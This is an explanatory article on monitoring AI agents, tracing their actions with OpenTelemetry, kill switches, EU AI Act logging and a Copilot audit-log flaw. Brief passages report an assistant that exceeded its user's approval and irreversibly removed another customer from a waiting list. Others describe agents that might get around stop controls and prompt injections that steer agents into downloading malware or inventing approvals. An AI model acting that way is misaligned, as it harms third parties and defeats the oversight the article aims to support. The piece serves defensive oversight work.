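# Monitoring AI agent systems and disconnecting one part safely

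## The parts of an AI agent, and what it means to watch or disconnect one

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions and other programs carry them out. A chatbot produces text for a person to read, but an agent can also query a company's database, send an email or move money, often without anyone approving each action. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) similarly distinguishes generative AI, which creates content, from agentic AI, which connects that ability to other software so that the system can plan and act without a human stepping in. Six agencies from five countries back the guidance, which CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May.

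An agent consists of several components, which are parts that can fail separately and that an operator can disconnect separately. A component may be a model, a database, a tool, a check, a credential or another agent. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes four abilities that these components provide: calling tools, reasoning about what to do next, keeping a memory and, in larger systems, exchanging messages with other agents. The orchestrator, also called the harness, is the program that connects the components. It calls the model, passes the model's requests to tools and controls what happens next.

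When an AI agent system goes wrong, its operators have to find the component at fault, and they usually prefer to switch off only that component, not the whole service. Monitoring and disconnection therefore belong together, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), in advice of 24 July, lists a way to interrupt or halt an agent alongside live monitoring, alerts and logs.

### One refund, step by step

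A hypothetical online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent has seven parts: an orchestrator, a model, a database of orders, a search over the shop's refund policy, a payment tool, a fraud check and a memory. A signed-in customer writes that the kettle in order 4471 arrived cracked and that she wants her £38 back.

The orchestrator receives her message and customer number. It sends the number to the memory, a store of notes from earlier conversations, which returns one line recording that a parcel of hers came late in March and she accepted a voucher. The orchestrator then sends the model a long text containing the shop's standing instructions, her message, the note from memory and a description of each tool. The model returns a request to look up order 4471, written as a short text in a fixed format. The model has no connection to the database, so the orchestrator runs the query,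 using a password that permits only reading. The database returns the order details: one kettle, £38, paid by card, delivered nine days ago, no refund so far.

The orchestrator adds these facts to the text and calls the model again, and the model returns a request to search the policy for "damaged on arrival". The policy search receives those words and returns the closest passage, under which the shop refunds damaged goods in full within 30 days. On the third call, the model returns a request to refund £38 on order 4471.

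That request would move money, so the orchestrator first sends it to the fraud check, an ordinary program with fixed rules. The check receives the customer number, the order number and the amount, compares them with the customer's recent refunds, and returns "allow" with a risk score of 12 out of 100. The orchestrator passes the order number and the amount to the payment tool only after it receives this result. The tool submits them to the shop's payment provider, an outside company, and returns "success" with a reference number. On its fourth and last call, the model receives that result and returns a polite reply. The orchestrator sends the reply to the customer and saves a note about the kettle in the memory.

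### Why agents are harder to debug than ordinary software

When conventional refund software goes wrong, a programmer can usually run it again with the same input, reproduce the failure and inspect the program's state at the faulty line. For an agent, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) treats the trajectory as the equivalent of that program state. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of what the agent observed, how it reasoned and which tools it called. Running the agent again is a poor substitute for this record because the same input can lead to different actions.

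Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, illustrate this with an imagined airline agent that approves a refund on three of five identical requests and denies it on the other two. They score consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds three times in five scores 0.04. They ran 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, five times on every task in two benchmarks, one a set of general research questions and the other a simulated customer-service desk. Outcome consistency was low across all the models. From run to run, the agents repeated the same kinds of action far more consistently than the order of those actions.

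The researchers had set the models' randomness control to zero wherever the provider allowed it, so part of the variation must have other causes, such as rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers. The figures come from only two benchmarks, with one orchestrator design for each, so they provide little evidence about any particular shop. Still, they are enough to show that a single successful test shouldn't be trusted. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) calls for repeated runs, and for more of them where results vary or mistakes would do more harm. The same variability affects investigations. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) treats the model's raw output as essential evidence because the model may not produce it again, even from the same input and instructions.

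An agent can also give a wrong answer without producing an error code. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical scheduling agent whose user wants to keep her old appointment until a new one is certain. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then finds no free slot, yet every tool call reports success. In the paper's other example, an expenses agent classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it, and every step in the record looks normal. If the refund agent's model wrote 4417 instead of 4471, the payment tool would likewise return "success" for a refund on the wrong order. *AgentRx* (2026), a study of how to diagnose failed runs, lists skipped confirmations and misread outputs alongside wrong tool calls, and a monitor that checks only for error codes could miss the first two.

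A similar case has already happened outside the laboratory. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) summarised an ABC News report of 10 August about an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant did what its user had asked, but it also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not approved and the assistant could not reverse.

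The remaining difficulty is that one part's output becomes another part's instruction. The model receives the shop's rules, the customer's complaint and the results of the policy search in a single stream of text. If the search returns an outdated page with a 90-day limit, the model will probably apply 90 days, and the mistake will show up in the payments even though the payment tool works correctly. Attackers exploit this by hiding commands in material that an agent will read, which is called prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate describes phishing emails with hidden prompts that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Problems between parts can also occur without an attacker. One practitioner whose comments appear in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) ranked coordination between agents above individual tool failures as a source of trouble.

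### Records, credentials and switches

A trace is the record of everything the components did for one request. A span is one timed operation within it. The kettle refund produces a trace of ten spans: four model calls, the memory read, the database query, the policy search, the fraud check, the payment and the memory write. Every span carries the same identifier, so an investigator can combine the entries from separate services into one timeline and find the step that went wrong when a refund fails.

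An audit log records who or what took each action, and with what permission, so that people can check afterwards. The shop's audit log would record that the refund agent used its payment credential to refund £38 on order 4471 at 14:02. It would not need to include the model's four calls.

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, defines credentials as the passwords and digital keys that let a program use an account or service. The refund agent holds two credentials, a read-only database password and an access token, which lets it act in the payment provider's system without a password. Revocation means cancelling a credential so that its holder loses access at once.

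A kill switch is a control, set up in advance, that quickly disables a component or a whole system. In the shop, it might be a setting outside the model's reach that makes the orchestrator reject every call to the payment tool. Instructing the model to stop on request would be a poor substitute. *The Law of Stop* argues that a stop must rely on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or get around. One of its examples is an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on the orders of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

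Stopping an agent early matters a great deal because a later repair cannot undo an irreversible action. In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues also report an experiment on 32 small workflows, including refund-like order processing, which they ran three times each. They planted a wrong decision in 72 of the 96 runs. With no intervention, half the runs avoided an unsafe operation. When repair began only after a run had finished and failed, the final result was right in 99% of runs, but the share that avoided an unsafe operation stayed at 50%. In the order-processing tasks, for example, every update left a permanent record, so the agent could correct an order's final status but could not erase the record that it had changed the wrong order. Interrupting the run as soon as a detector noticed the error raised the share that avoided an unsafe operation to 87.5%. The detector found all 72 planted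 errors with no false alarms, but a shop should not expect it to do as well on errors that nobody planted.

An agent system needs a plan for when one of its checks stops working. If the fraud check crashes overnight and the shop has built it to fail open, the orchestrator keeps paying refunds without checking them. If it fails closed, the orchestrator blocks every refund, including legitimate ones. A fallback is the component or procedure that takes over when another stops working. Here it could be a queue that staff work through in the morning, or a simpler rule that pays anything under £20 and holds the rest.

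A masked fault is an error whose effects are hidden by another component and appear when someone removes that component. Suppose the payment provider sometimes takes more than ten seconds to answer. The orchestrator then treats the payment as failed and repeats the refund step, starting from the fraud check, even though the first payment went through. The fraud check blocks the repeat because its rules allow one refund per order, so the customer gets her £38 once. Nobody wrote that rule with retries in mind, and the only sign of the retry error is a line in the fraud check's own log. If the shop turns off the fraud check for an afternoon, it starts paying some customers twice.

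### Where to cut, and what keeps running

An operator can disconnect an agent at six kinds of place.

| Place | What the cut does in the refund agent | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The orchestrator stops calling the model, or goes back to an earlier version | The tools, the credentials and any payment already on its way |
| Tool | The orchestrator refuses all calls to the payment tool | The model, which can still read orders and may promise refunds that nobody pays |
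| Data source | The orchestrator stops querying the policy search, or clears the memory | The payment tool, now acting on requests that the model writes without the policy |
| Credential | The payment provider revokes the access token | The orchestrator, which keeps sending requests and collecting refusals, and every other credential |
| Link between agents | The orchestrator stops sending tasks to a second agent that books couriers for returned goods | The courier agent, with every task it has already accepted |
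| Whole system | The operator stops the orchestrator | Payments in progress, courier bookings, scheduled jobs and any token that nobody has revoked |

An agent can also be partly disconnected. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests switching an agent to read-only tools, requiring approval for high-impact actions or disabling a single suspicious plugin, and advises making containment reversible. The shop could leave the payment tool connected and have a person approve each refund. The Coalition for Secure AI advises matching the response to the system's design, which means resetting the memory if there is one, quarantining the data source if the model retrieves documents, and disabling tools if the model acts through them.

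Revoking an agent's credential may not end all the access it gave, because the agent may have passed some of that access on. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual "kill switch" for agents, under which revoking a credential also revokes every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents further down the chain. A shop would have to find out whether its payment provider works that way. If not, the courier agent could keep a token that the refund agent obtained for it, even after the shop revokes the refund agent's credential.

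Stopping the whole system may not stop everything it has started. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, points out that an agent may have delegated work, scheduled a future action or started a program that keeps running without it. Stopping the agent can also trigger a new task if another program is set to start one when the agent's regular signal ceases. Lu proposes disabling that task first and, where the service has to continue, letting a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops. These precautions rely on records of what each agent has started. If the records are incomplete, the operator may have to interrupt unrelated work as well. Lu is writing about test environments, whose owners control most of what is in them. The operator of a live shop has less control, since the payment provider belongs to someone else.

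### Five questions before removing a part

Robert Saul manages the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers respond to security incidents. In slides for a May workshop held by NIST (2026), the US standards institute, he warned that disconnecting part of an AI system can do more damage than the attacker. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2026) says that killing an agent corrupts the data of systems downstream, rolling back a model breaks services that depend on it, and isolating a database that the model searches can take down production. He gives no count of such cases, but he plausibly attributes them to customers improvising during the incident because nobody had worked out beforehand which business function each component supports. He recommends a decision tree for every component that lists the options for containing it, the downsides of each option, and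 the name of whoever may accept those downsides.

Five questions cover most of what such a tree needs for a single component. The fraud check shows why each is worth asking.

1. What does the part supply? The check supplies a verdict on each refund. It also supplies the risk score, and if the shop uses that score to pick conversations for a manager to read, the manager's list is empty the next morning.

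2. What does it prevent? It blocks fraudulent claims, which is its stated job, and it blocks the duplicate payments from the retry error, which appears in no description of it. How far the risk rises after a removal depends on how much of what the check stopped would get past everything else.

3. What access survives it? The payment token remains valid, so the model's requests now reach the provider with nothing in between. The check's own credential for reading customers' refund histories remains valid too, until someone revokes it. Saul finds that the service accounts, keys and tokens that AI systems create often never reach the inventories that incident responders work from, and then nobody knows how to revoke them.

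4. Where does its work go? If the shop handles 400 refunds a day and its staff can judge 60, a fail-closed check leaves 340 customers waiting by the first evening. If the check fails open, the work goes to nobody.

5. What evidence disappears with it? The check's log holds the only sign of the retry error, and new entries stop the moment the check does. If the operator deletes the component along with its storage, the old entries go as well. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore puts forensic copies before containment. Copies help only if the component kept a log to begin with, and Saul reports that customers often lack the records an investigation of an AI system needs, from the text that went into and came out of the model to the history of which model version was running.

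## Deciding what to record: the OpenTelemetry format and the EU AI Act

An investigator can use only what the components recorded at the time, so an operator has to choose which fields to record before anything fails. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose tools collect traces and logs from software, publishes a common format for agent traces. The EU AI Act requires companies to keep logs of high-risk AI systems. Operators still have to make their own choices, because the format leaves out the most revealing values by default and the Act specifies very few fields.

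### How a trace holds together

The refund agent's components may run on different machines, so distributed tracing links the spans of a request by a shared trace identifier. The orchestrator generates this identifier at random when the customer's message arrives. Each span also records its own identifier and that of its parent, the span that started it. A viewer program can use the parent identifiers to draw the spans as a tree. According to Future AGI, a vendor of tracing software, a span also contains a start time, an end time, a status and a set of attributes, which are named fields such as the model's name.

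Each request has to carry the identifiers. Under the Trace Context web standard, the caller adds a header with four parts: a version number, the trace identifier, the identifier of the calling span and a flag that shows whether the caller is keeping the trace. When the orchestrator calls the fraud check, the check reads this header and creates a span with the same trace identifier and the orchestrator's span as its parent. If the check then queries a service that holds past refunds, it sends a new header with its own span identifier in place of the orchestrator's. If a component drops the header, whatever it calls will start a new trace, which breaks the tree.

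The payment provider is a separate company and may ignore the header. The shop can still match the two companies' records if its payment span stores the provider's reference number. A task for the courier agent may wait in a queue for an hour, so the orchestrator has to write the identifiers into the task itself.

The tree shows which operation started which. This is of limited use for an agent because the orchestrator starts nearly everything, so most spans have the same parent. The tree does not show that the amount in a payment request came from a particular database result. To establish that, an investigator has to follow the value from span to span.

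### OpenTelemetry's names for agent operations

OpenTelemetry gives operations and attributes fixed names, so one search can work across products from different companies. According to the database company Greptime (2026), the project's work on AI began in April 2024, when it formed a group that at first covered only calls to language models. Four operations now cover most of what the refund agent does. The table is based on OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

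| Operation | What the span covers | Main fields, where available | Fields that the operator must switch on |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | One run of the agent | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier | Messages, standing instructions, tool definitions |
| `chat` | One call to a model | Provider, model requested, model that answered, token counts, reason the model stopped, error type | Messages in and out, standing instructions, tool definitions |
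| `retrieval` | One search of a data source | Data source identifier, error type | Search text, documents found and their scores |
| `execute_tool` | One tool call | Tool's name and description, call identifier, error type | Arguments and result |

Recording both the model requested and the model that responded is useful when a provider substitutes a newer version without notice. The format also defines operations for creating an agent and for turning text into numbers for a search. It does not define one for the fraud check, because that is an ordinary program that the orchestrator calls without a request from the model. The shop's developers would have to define a span for it themselves.

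OpenTelemetry treats instructions, user messages and model outputs as sensitive and often large, so tracing software should leave them out by default and let the operator opt in. An operator who opts in can put the text on the spans, which suits test systems, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for live systems where volume or privacy is a concern, since engineers can then see timings without seeing customers' messages. The April 2026 version did not yet define a common format for those references and listed it as a to-do.

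The format is unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* lists its status as "Development". The June edition of Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported that the project was moving the AI conventions to a separate repository so that the group could work at its own pace, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* now redirects readers there. OpenTelemetry created the repository on 5 May, and it had 123 open issues by 22 May, according to a copy of its details on the index site Ecosyste.ms (OpenTelemetry, 2026). Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), a post for the software company TrueFoundry, reported that the conventions were still in development on 21 August, with no official release.

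Names can therefore change under an operator who adopts the format now. Version 1.41.0 of the conventions, for instance, made the tool's name a required part of tool span names, which the May edition of Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) lists as a breaking change. Libraries built on version 1.36.0 or earlier should keep emitting the old names unless the operator opts in to the new ones, so two libraries in one system may follow different versions. Names also differ between rival formats. According to a talk abstract for Open Source Summit Europe (2026), OpenInference, OpenLLMetry and others solve the same problems with incompatible attribute names. A search for one name will miss spans that use another. OpenTelemetry has a converter for OpenInference and OpenLLMetry, and an operator can also store the version of the conventions with each trace.

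### A failed refund, span by span

Suppose the shop also sells in the United States, and a customer there asks for a refund on order 5120, an $80 coffee grinder that arrived broken. The night before, a developer changed the order database to store prices in whole cents, so the price field now holds 8000 instead of 80.00. Nobody has updated the agent. The trace has the same ten steps as the kettle refund, under an eleventh span that covers the whole run.

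| Span | Basic fields | Content, if the shop has switched it on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. `invoke_agent` | Refund agent, version 3.2; no error | The customer's message and the final reply |
| 2. Memory read | No error | No earlier notes |
| 3. `chat` | No error | Request to look up order 5120 |
| 4. `execute_tool`, order lookup | No error | Result: order 5120, paid by card, price 8000 |
| 5. `chat` | No error | Request to search the refund policy |
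| 6. `retrieval`, refund policy | No error | Policy page 12, score 0.91 |
| 7. `chat` | No error | Request to refund 8000 on order 5120 |
| 8. Fraud check | No error | Allow, risk score 9 |
| 9. `execute_tool`, payment | Error: amount exceeds original charge | Arguments: order 5120, amount 8000 |
| 10. `chat` | No error | An apology for a technical problem |
| 11. Memory write | No error | Note that the refund did not go through |

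The fraud check lets the request through because its rules count a customer's refunds but don't check the order's price. The payment provider refuses the request because it will not refund more than the customer paid.

With content recording switched on, an investigator can work backwards from the error. The payment tool received 8000, and its description, which the format recommends recording, specifies that the amount is in dollars. Span 7 shows that the model asked for 8000, and span 4 shows that it copied the figure correctly from the database. The database's figure was also correct, but it was in cents. Yesterday's traces show prices like 80.00 in the same field, and if the shop also records the version of the database's schema (the definition of its fields), the investigator can date the change to last night. The agent tables have no attribute for that version, so the shop has to add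 one.

A log with only names, times and errors would omit all this. It would show ten spans without an error and one failed payment, so an engineer would reasonably suspect the payment provider. She might switch to a backup that sends refunds by bank transfer and has no record of the original charge. The first provider's limit had been masking the unit error, so the next customer with an $80 order would then receive $8,000, and every span in that trace would be marked successful.

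Basic fields are enough to diagnose some failures. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* opens with an agent that takes 45 seconds to answer a simple question. Start and end times show whether the delay came from the model, a slow tool or repeated attempts, without anyone having to read the conversation.

### Starting from an investigator's questions

Few operators can keep everything, but the coffee grinder case shows that keeping only errors is not enough. A workable method is to write down the questions an investigator would ask after a failure and keep the fields that answer them. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026, contains ten criteria the shop can use to decide what those questions should cover. Three concern where a logging tool observes the agent, five what it records, and two how it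 captures the data. The table applies the first eight to the refund agent.

| Question | Fields that would answer it | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Which records belong to this complaint? | Trace and conversation identifiers, order number | Execution |
| Which calls did the agent make, and which failed? | Operation, tool name, error type | Invocation |
| Did another agent or company take part? | Sender, receiver, task identifier, provider's reference number | Communication |
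| What state was the system in? | Agent version, schema version, notes in the memory | Execution context |
| Which values went in and came out? | Amount, currency and unit, tool result | Input and result |
| When did each step happen, and what did it use? | Start and end times, token counts | Runtime metadata |
| Why did the agent choose this action? | Any plan or explanation that the model wrote | Reasoning |
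| What permitted the action? | Credential identifier, its limits, the approval or rule that applied | Permission information |

The two remaining criteria distinguish recording inside the agent's software from recording at its edges, for example at a gateway that every call to the payment provider passes through. The orchestrator can link a refund to its conversation, but it logs the amount before sending it. If a bug changes the amount afterwards, only the gateway's log will show the amount actually sent. The gateway can link a call to a conversation only if the call carries the trace identifier. Wang and colleagues found that few logging tools record in both places. AgentSight, which works from outside, monitors the agent's encrypted traffic and its calls to the operating system without changing the agent's code.

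The shop can test its list of fields before an incident happens. An engineer plants a fault, such as the change from dollars to cents, in a test copy of the system and gives a colleague only the chosen fields. If the colleague cannot find the cause, the list needs another field. If nobody uses a field across many such tests, the shop can consider deleting it, unless a law requires it. In the coffee grinder example, the colleague needs the order number, the price and amount with their units, the schema version, the tool names and the error, none of which contains text the customer wrote.

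A long log can still fail this test. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey's abstract that detailed logs "do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence". Of the 16 logging approaches they compared, most record individual calls well, but fewer preserve the links between agents or between an agent and an outside service, and fewer still record reasoning or permissions. They also point out that records with the same structure may differ in meaning, as the shop's price field did when it held dollars one day and cents the next. They compared designs and did not measure how often investigators reached the right answer, so the survey is better evidence that fields are missing than that their absence makes investigations fail.

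An agent's reasoning is the hardest missing information to recover afterwards. A system called Watson reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs, but the result is another program's inference. An explanation that the agent's own model wrote at the time is better evidence of what the system produced, though it may not describe what led to the choice. An investigator of the $8,000 request would do better to trace where the figure came from than to rely on either kind of explanation.

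### The cost of keeping the text

Recording the full text takes more storage than the length of a conversation suggests, because the orchestrator resends the earlier steps with every model call. If the standing text has size S, each step adds k, and the agent makes n calls without trimming anything, the total input is nS + kn(n − 1)/2. With 8 kilobytes of standing text and 2 more per step, a refund with four calls produces 44 kilobytes of input. A coding agent that makes 200 calls produces about 41 megabytes, roughly 940 times as much text for 50 times as many calls. Storing each message once and referring to it from the spans avoids most of the repetition.

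At 20,000 requests a day, six months of the refund agent's full inputs would come to about 160 gigabytes, which is cheap to store on ordinary disks, though a monitoring company may charge far more. Privacy is a harder constraint than storage. A customer who explains that a heating pad burned her has put medical information into the trace, and everyone who can search the traces can read it. OpenTelemetry attaches warnings about personal data to the message fields and allows operators to filter or shorten them. It also provides for a hook, a piece of the operator's own code that can alter messages before the tracing software records them. The shop could use one to replace names and addresses with codes. Credentials need the same care. An investigator can work from an identifier for the payment token, without seeing the token itself.

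Restricting access also makes problems harder to investigate. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's privacy controls limited what its engineers could examine while they looked for the cause of worse answers from its models. The shop could let an engineer open a single customer's messages for a stated reason and record that she did so.

### What a 5% sample loses

Many operators save money by sampling, which means keeping only some traces. The simplest method is to choose at random, when a request starts, whether to keep its trace. The flag in the trace header then passes that decision to every other component. Suppose the shop keeps 5% of its 20,000 daily traces, or 1,000 a day, and a rare fault affects two requests a day. On average, it will keep only one trace of the fault every ten days. If a customer complains about a request, there is a 95% chance that its trace was not kept.

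If a fault has occurred n times, the chance that at least one trace of it was kept is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is about 10% after the first day and 51% after a week. The fault must occur 59 times, which takes about a month, before the chance reaches 95%. A smarter sampling rule at the start of a model call would not help much, because the fields available then don't predict whether a refund will go wrong. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, software should supply the operation, the provider, the requested model and the server's address when the call starts, so that a sampling rule can use them.

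With tail sampling, the shop decides whether to keep a trace only once the trace has finished. It could keep every trace with an error and 5% of the rest. If the two faulty requests are the day's only errors, it keeps about 1,002 traces, including both faulty ones, instead of 1,000. This rule works for the refused $8,000 refund, but it would miss an $8,000 bank transfer that reported success. A safer rule keeps every trace in which the agent called the payment tool. With 400 such traces a day and 5% of the other 19,600, the shop stores 1,380, or 6.9% of the total.

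Tail sampling requires holding every span until the trace ends, usually in a collector, a program that gathers spans from all the components. Datadog reported in May that changing any setting in OpenTelemetry's collector restarts all of its parts, and that each restart erases the spans held in memory for tail sampling. An operator who changes the settings during an incident could therefore lose the traces of requests still in progress. The OpenTelemetry project has accepted a proposal to restart only the affected parts and plans to introduce the change in stages. Long requests cause a similar problem. If a refund waits overnight for a manager's approval, the collector will probably have decided whether to keep the trace before the payment happens.

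OpenTelemetry advises that a hook for storing messages should run whether or not a span is sampled. A shop may therefore keep the private text of a customer's conversation while discarding the spans that record its timings and errors, so it should decide on sampling and text storage together.

Unlike traces, an audit log has to account for every payment. The shop can sample its traces and still write one short audit entry for each refund. If it sampled the audit entries too, nobody could tell whether a missing entry meant that nothing had happened. Similarly, a dashboard looks equally empty when nothing has happened and when the system has stopped reporting, as OpenTelemetry (2026) notes in a November post on missing data.

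### What the EU AI Act requires

The logging duties in the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) apply to high-risk systems, which include AI that screens job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness, or serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts. A kettle shop's refund agent most likely falls outside these duties, so an agent that ranks job applications is a better example of a system they cover. Operators of agents that fall outside them can still follow voluntary logging advice, such as the Australian Signals Directorate's.

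Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that amendments had moved them to 2 December 2027 for the specific uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The Act lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The provider of the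 recruitment agent has to work out its own list, and could reasonably start with the investigator's questions.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers respectively to keep the automatically generated logs they control for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. Six months may be too short for an applicant who is rejected in January and learns why in August. The Act sets no sampling rate, but a provider that randomly discards 95% of its traces would struggle to show that the rest help identify risks, unless a separate log covers every ranking.

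Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state. If someone stops the recruitment agent after it has scored 200 of 500 applicants, a safe state might mean that no recruiter sees those scores until someone has dealt with the other 300. The log has to show where the agent stopped so that the deployer can tell which applicants still need attention.

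Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend use of a system if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. Suspending use can leave the system unchanged, so it is easier to reconcile with the duty to preserve evidence than a repair is.

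That duty comes from Article 73, which covers serious incidents. The Act defines these as incidents that lead to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A provider must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, but within ten days for a death and two for the disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

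The rule requires the provider to inform the authorities, not to get their permission. It applies to investigations that alter the system, but the Act doesn't list which alterations count. Clearing the agent's memory or returning to an earlier model to see whether the fault disappears seems clearly to count. Using a control outside the agent to block its access to applicants' files changes much less. Either way, a provider is better off if it has already copied the model version, settings, memory and logs, because the authorities can still examine the system as it was.

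### Who allowed the action

For biometric identification, the Act requires the log to identify the people who verified a result. OpenTelemetry's agent tables would be of little help with that, because they have attributes for the agent's name, identifier and version and for the model and its provider, but none for the person who authorised an action or the permission that covered it. The trace of the $8,000 request shows that version 3.2 of the refund agent called the payment tool, but not whether a manager had approved the call or a standing rule had allowed it. An auditor can object that such a record leaves out who is responsible for what the agent did.

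However, engineers use traces to find faults, and adding a named person to every span would put personal data in a system that many of them can search. Permissions could be recorded in the audit log instead and linked to the trace by its identifier. This works only if someone builds the audit log, and the survey by Wang and colleagues suggests that many designs leave permissions out altogether.

The survey describes several proposals for restoring the missing information. Mishra and colleagues route delegated calls through a shared gateway between agents and outside tools, which links each action to the authorisation behind it. Pathak and colleagues add fields for the sending and receiving agents, the chain of earlier steps and details of access to the trace data. A general change to OpenTelemetry could make such fields easier to add. Datadog reported in June that version 1.58.0 of the OpenTelemetry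 specification lets a developer attach attributes once to a stretch of work, and every span and log entry within it inherits them. Once the software libraries support this feature, the shop could attach an approval number at the start of a refund and find it on every later record.

An approval number written by the orchestrator does not prove that the payment was approved. If the model can supply the number, a hidden instruction in a customer's message might lead it to invent one. A gateway provides stronger evidence if it looks up the approval and forwards the payment only when it finds a match. Separate credentials also help, because if the refund agent and the courier agent share one token, the payment provider's log cannot show which of them acted.

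A gateway can record only the calls that pass through it. If the refund agent has a second route to the payment provider, such as an old password left in its settings, the gateway won't record refunds made by that route. An audit log can also miss actions that took the normal route, as happened with Microsoft's Copilot, which could read a file without leaving the expected entry.

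## When the record is incomplete: Microsoft Copilot's audit logs

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It answers questions using the emails, chats and files that the user already has permission to open. Microsoft keeps an audit log of these interactions and suggests searching it to check whether someone used a sensitive file in a Copilot prompt. For part of 2025, and probably for longer, that search could miss a file that Copilot had read and summarised.

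### The missing file names

Zack Korman found the flaw by accident on 4 July 2025, while trying to generate Copilot log entries to test a feature that his company, the security-training firm Pistachio, was developing. He reports in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* that Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents while the log showed no access to the file. He then found that a user could cause this on purpose. An employee leaving for a competitor could use the flaw to hide what they had read through Copilot, though it gave them no access to files they couldn't already open.

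Korman reported the problem to Microsoft immediately. On 7 July Microsoft marked the report as "reproducing", and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed. On 2 August Microsoft told him the full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish a day later. It rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical". On a call on 14 August, Microsoft told him it had no plans to inform customers.

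Microsoft appears to have published no account of its own, so its position here comes from the replies that Korman quotes. Microsoft told him that it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, because customers would receive the fix automatically. heise online's *AI assistant* points out that Microsoft had promised a year earlier to issue CVEs for critical cloud flaws even when customers had nothing to install. Korman concedes that a flaw rated "important" falls outside that promise. His better objection is that customers still had to reassess their existing records, since the fix could not add file names to old entries.

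They also had limited time to do it. Audit data is kept for up to 180 days, or up to 365 with a more expensive licence, according to Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026). At those limits, the last affected records would have expired in February or August 2026. A company that learned of the flaw later could examine them only if it had exported a copy.

Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had publicly shown the problem before Korman's report, at the Black Hat conference in August 2024, according to heise online. Records from before mid-2024 also have an empty field for accessed files, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Better Copilot Audit Records and Copilot Chat Appears in Classic Outlook* (May 2024).

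The sources differ on what was missing. Pistachio describes the log as empty, while Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an entry that lacked the file's name. If the second description is right, an investigator could still see that an employee had used Copilot at a certain time, although a search for the file would fail in either case.

Nobody has published a count of the affected records. Korman thinks the log is probably wrong at any organisation that had Copilot licences, because he came across the flaw without looking for it, but he has no screenshot of an accidental case. The evidence that the flaw existed is much stronger than the evidence for how often it occurred. In one reassuring test after the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros tried a similar request, and the new audit record listed the files.

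### Recording at the data source

Korman's tests suggest that the list of files depended on how Copilot put its answer together, though Microsoft has not confirmed this. The shop's record of order lookups would have the same weakness if the shop compiled it from the refund agent's replies to customers. If the model read order 4471 but never mentioned it, the record would omit that lookup.

A more dependable design has the order database write an entry each time it returns an order, because neither the model's later output nor the customer's wording can suppress that entry. SharePoint, the Microsoft service that stores many of the files Copilot reads, already logs a `FileAccessed` event when a person opens a file. Korman notes that a read by Copilot produces a `CopilotInteraction` record instead. He considers this correct because a `FileAccessed` event would suggest that the user had opened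 the file directly. SharePoint could avoid that confusion by logging the read with a field that identifies Copilot as the program that read the file.

A company with both records could compare them. If SharePoint recorded 200 reads by Copilot in a day and Copilot's own log listed only 188 of them, the company could investigate the other 12. Comparing individual reads could have exposed the flaw even if nobody knew its cause.

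The storage record has gaps too. If an employee asks Copilot 30 questions in an hour, SharePoint might record her name, the file and the time, but not which question led to the read. To link each read to a question, Copilot would have to send an identifier for the question with every request to SharePoint, much like a trace identifier passed between components. The storage record also can't show whether anything from the file reached the answer, because an assistant may open several files and use only one.

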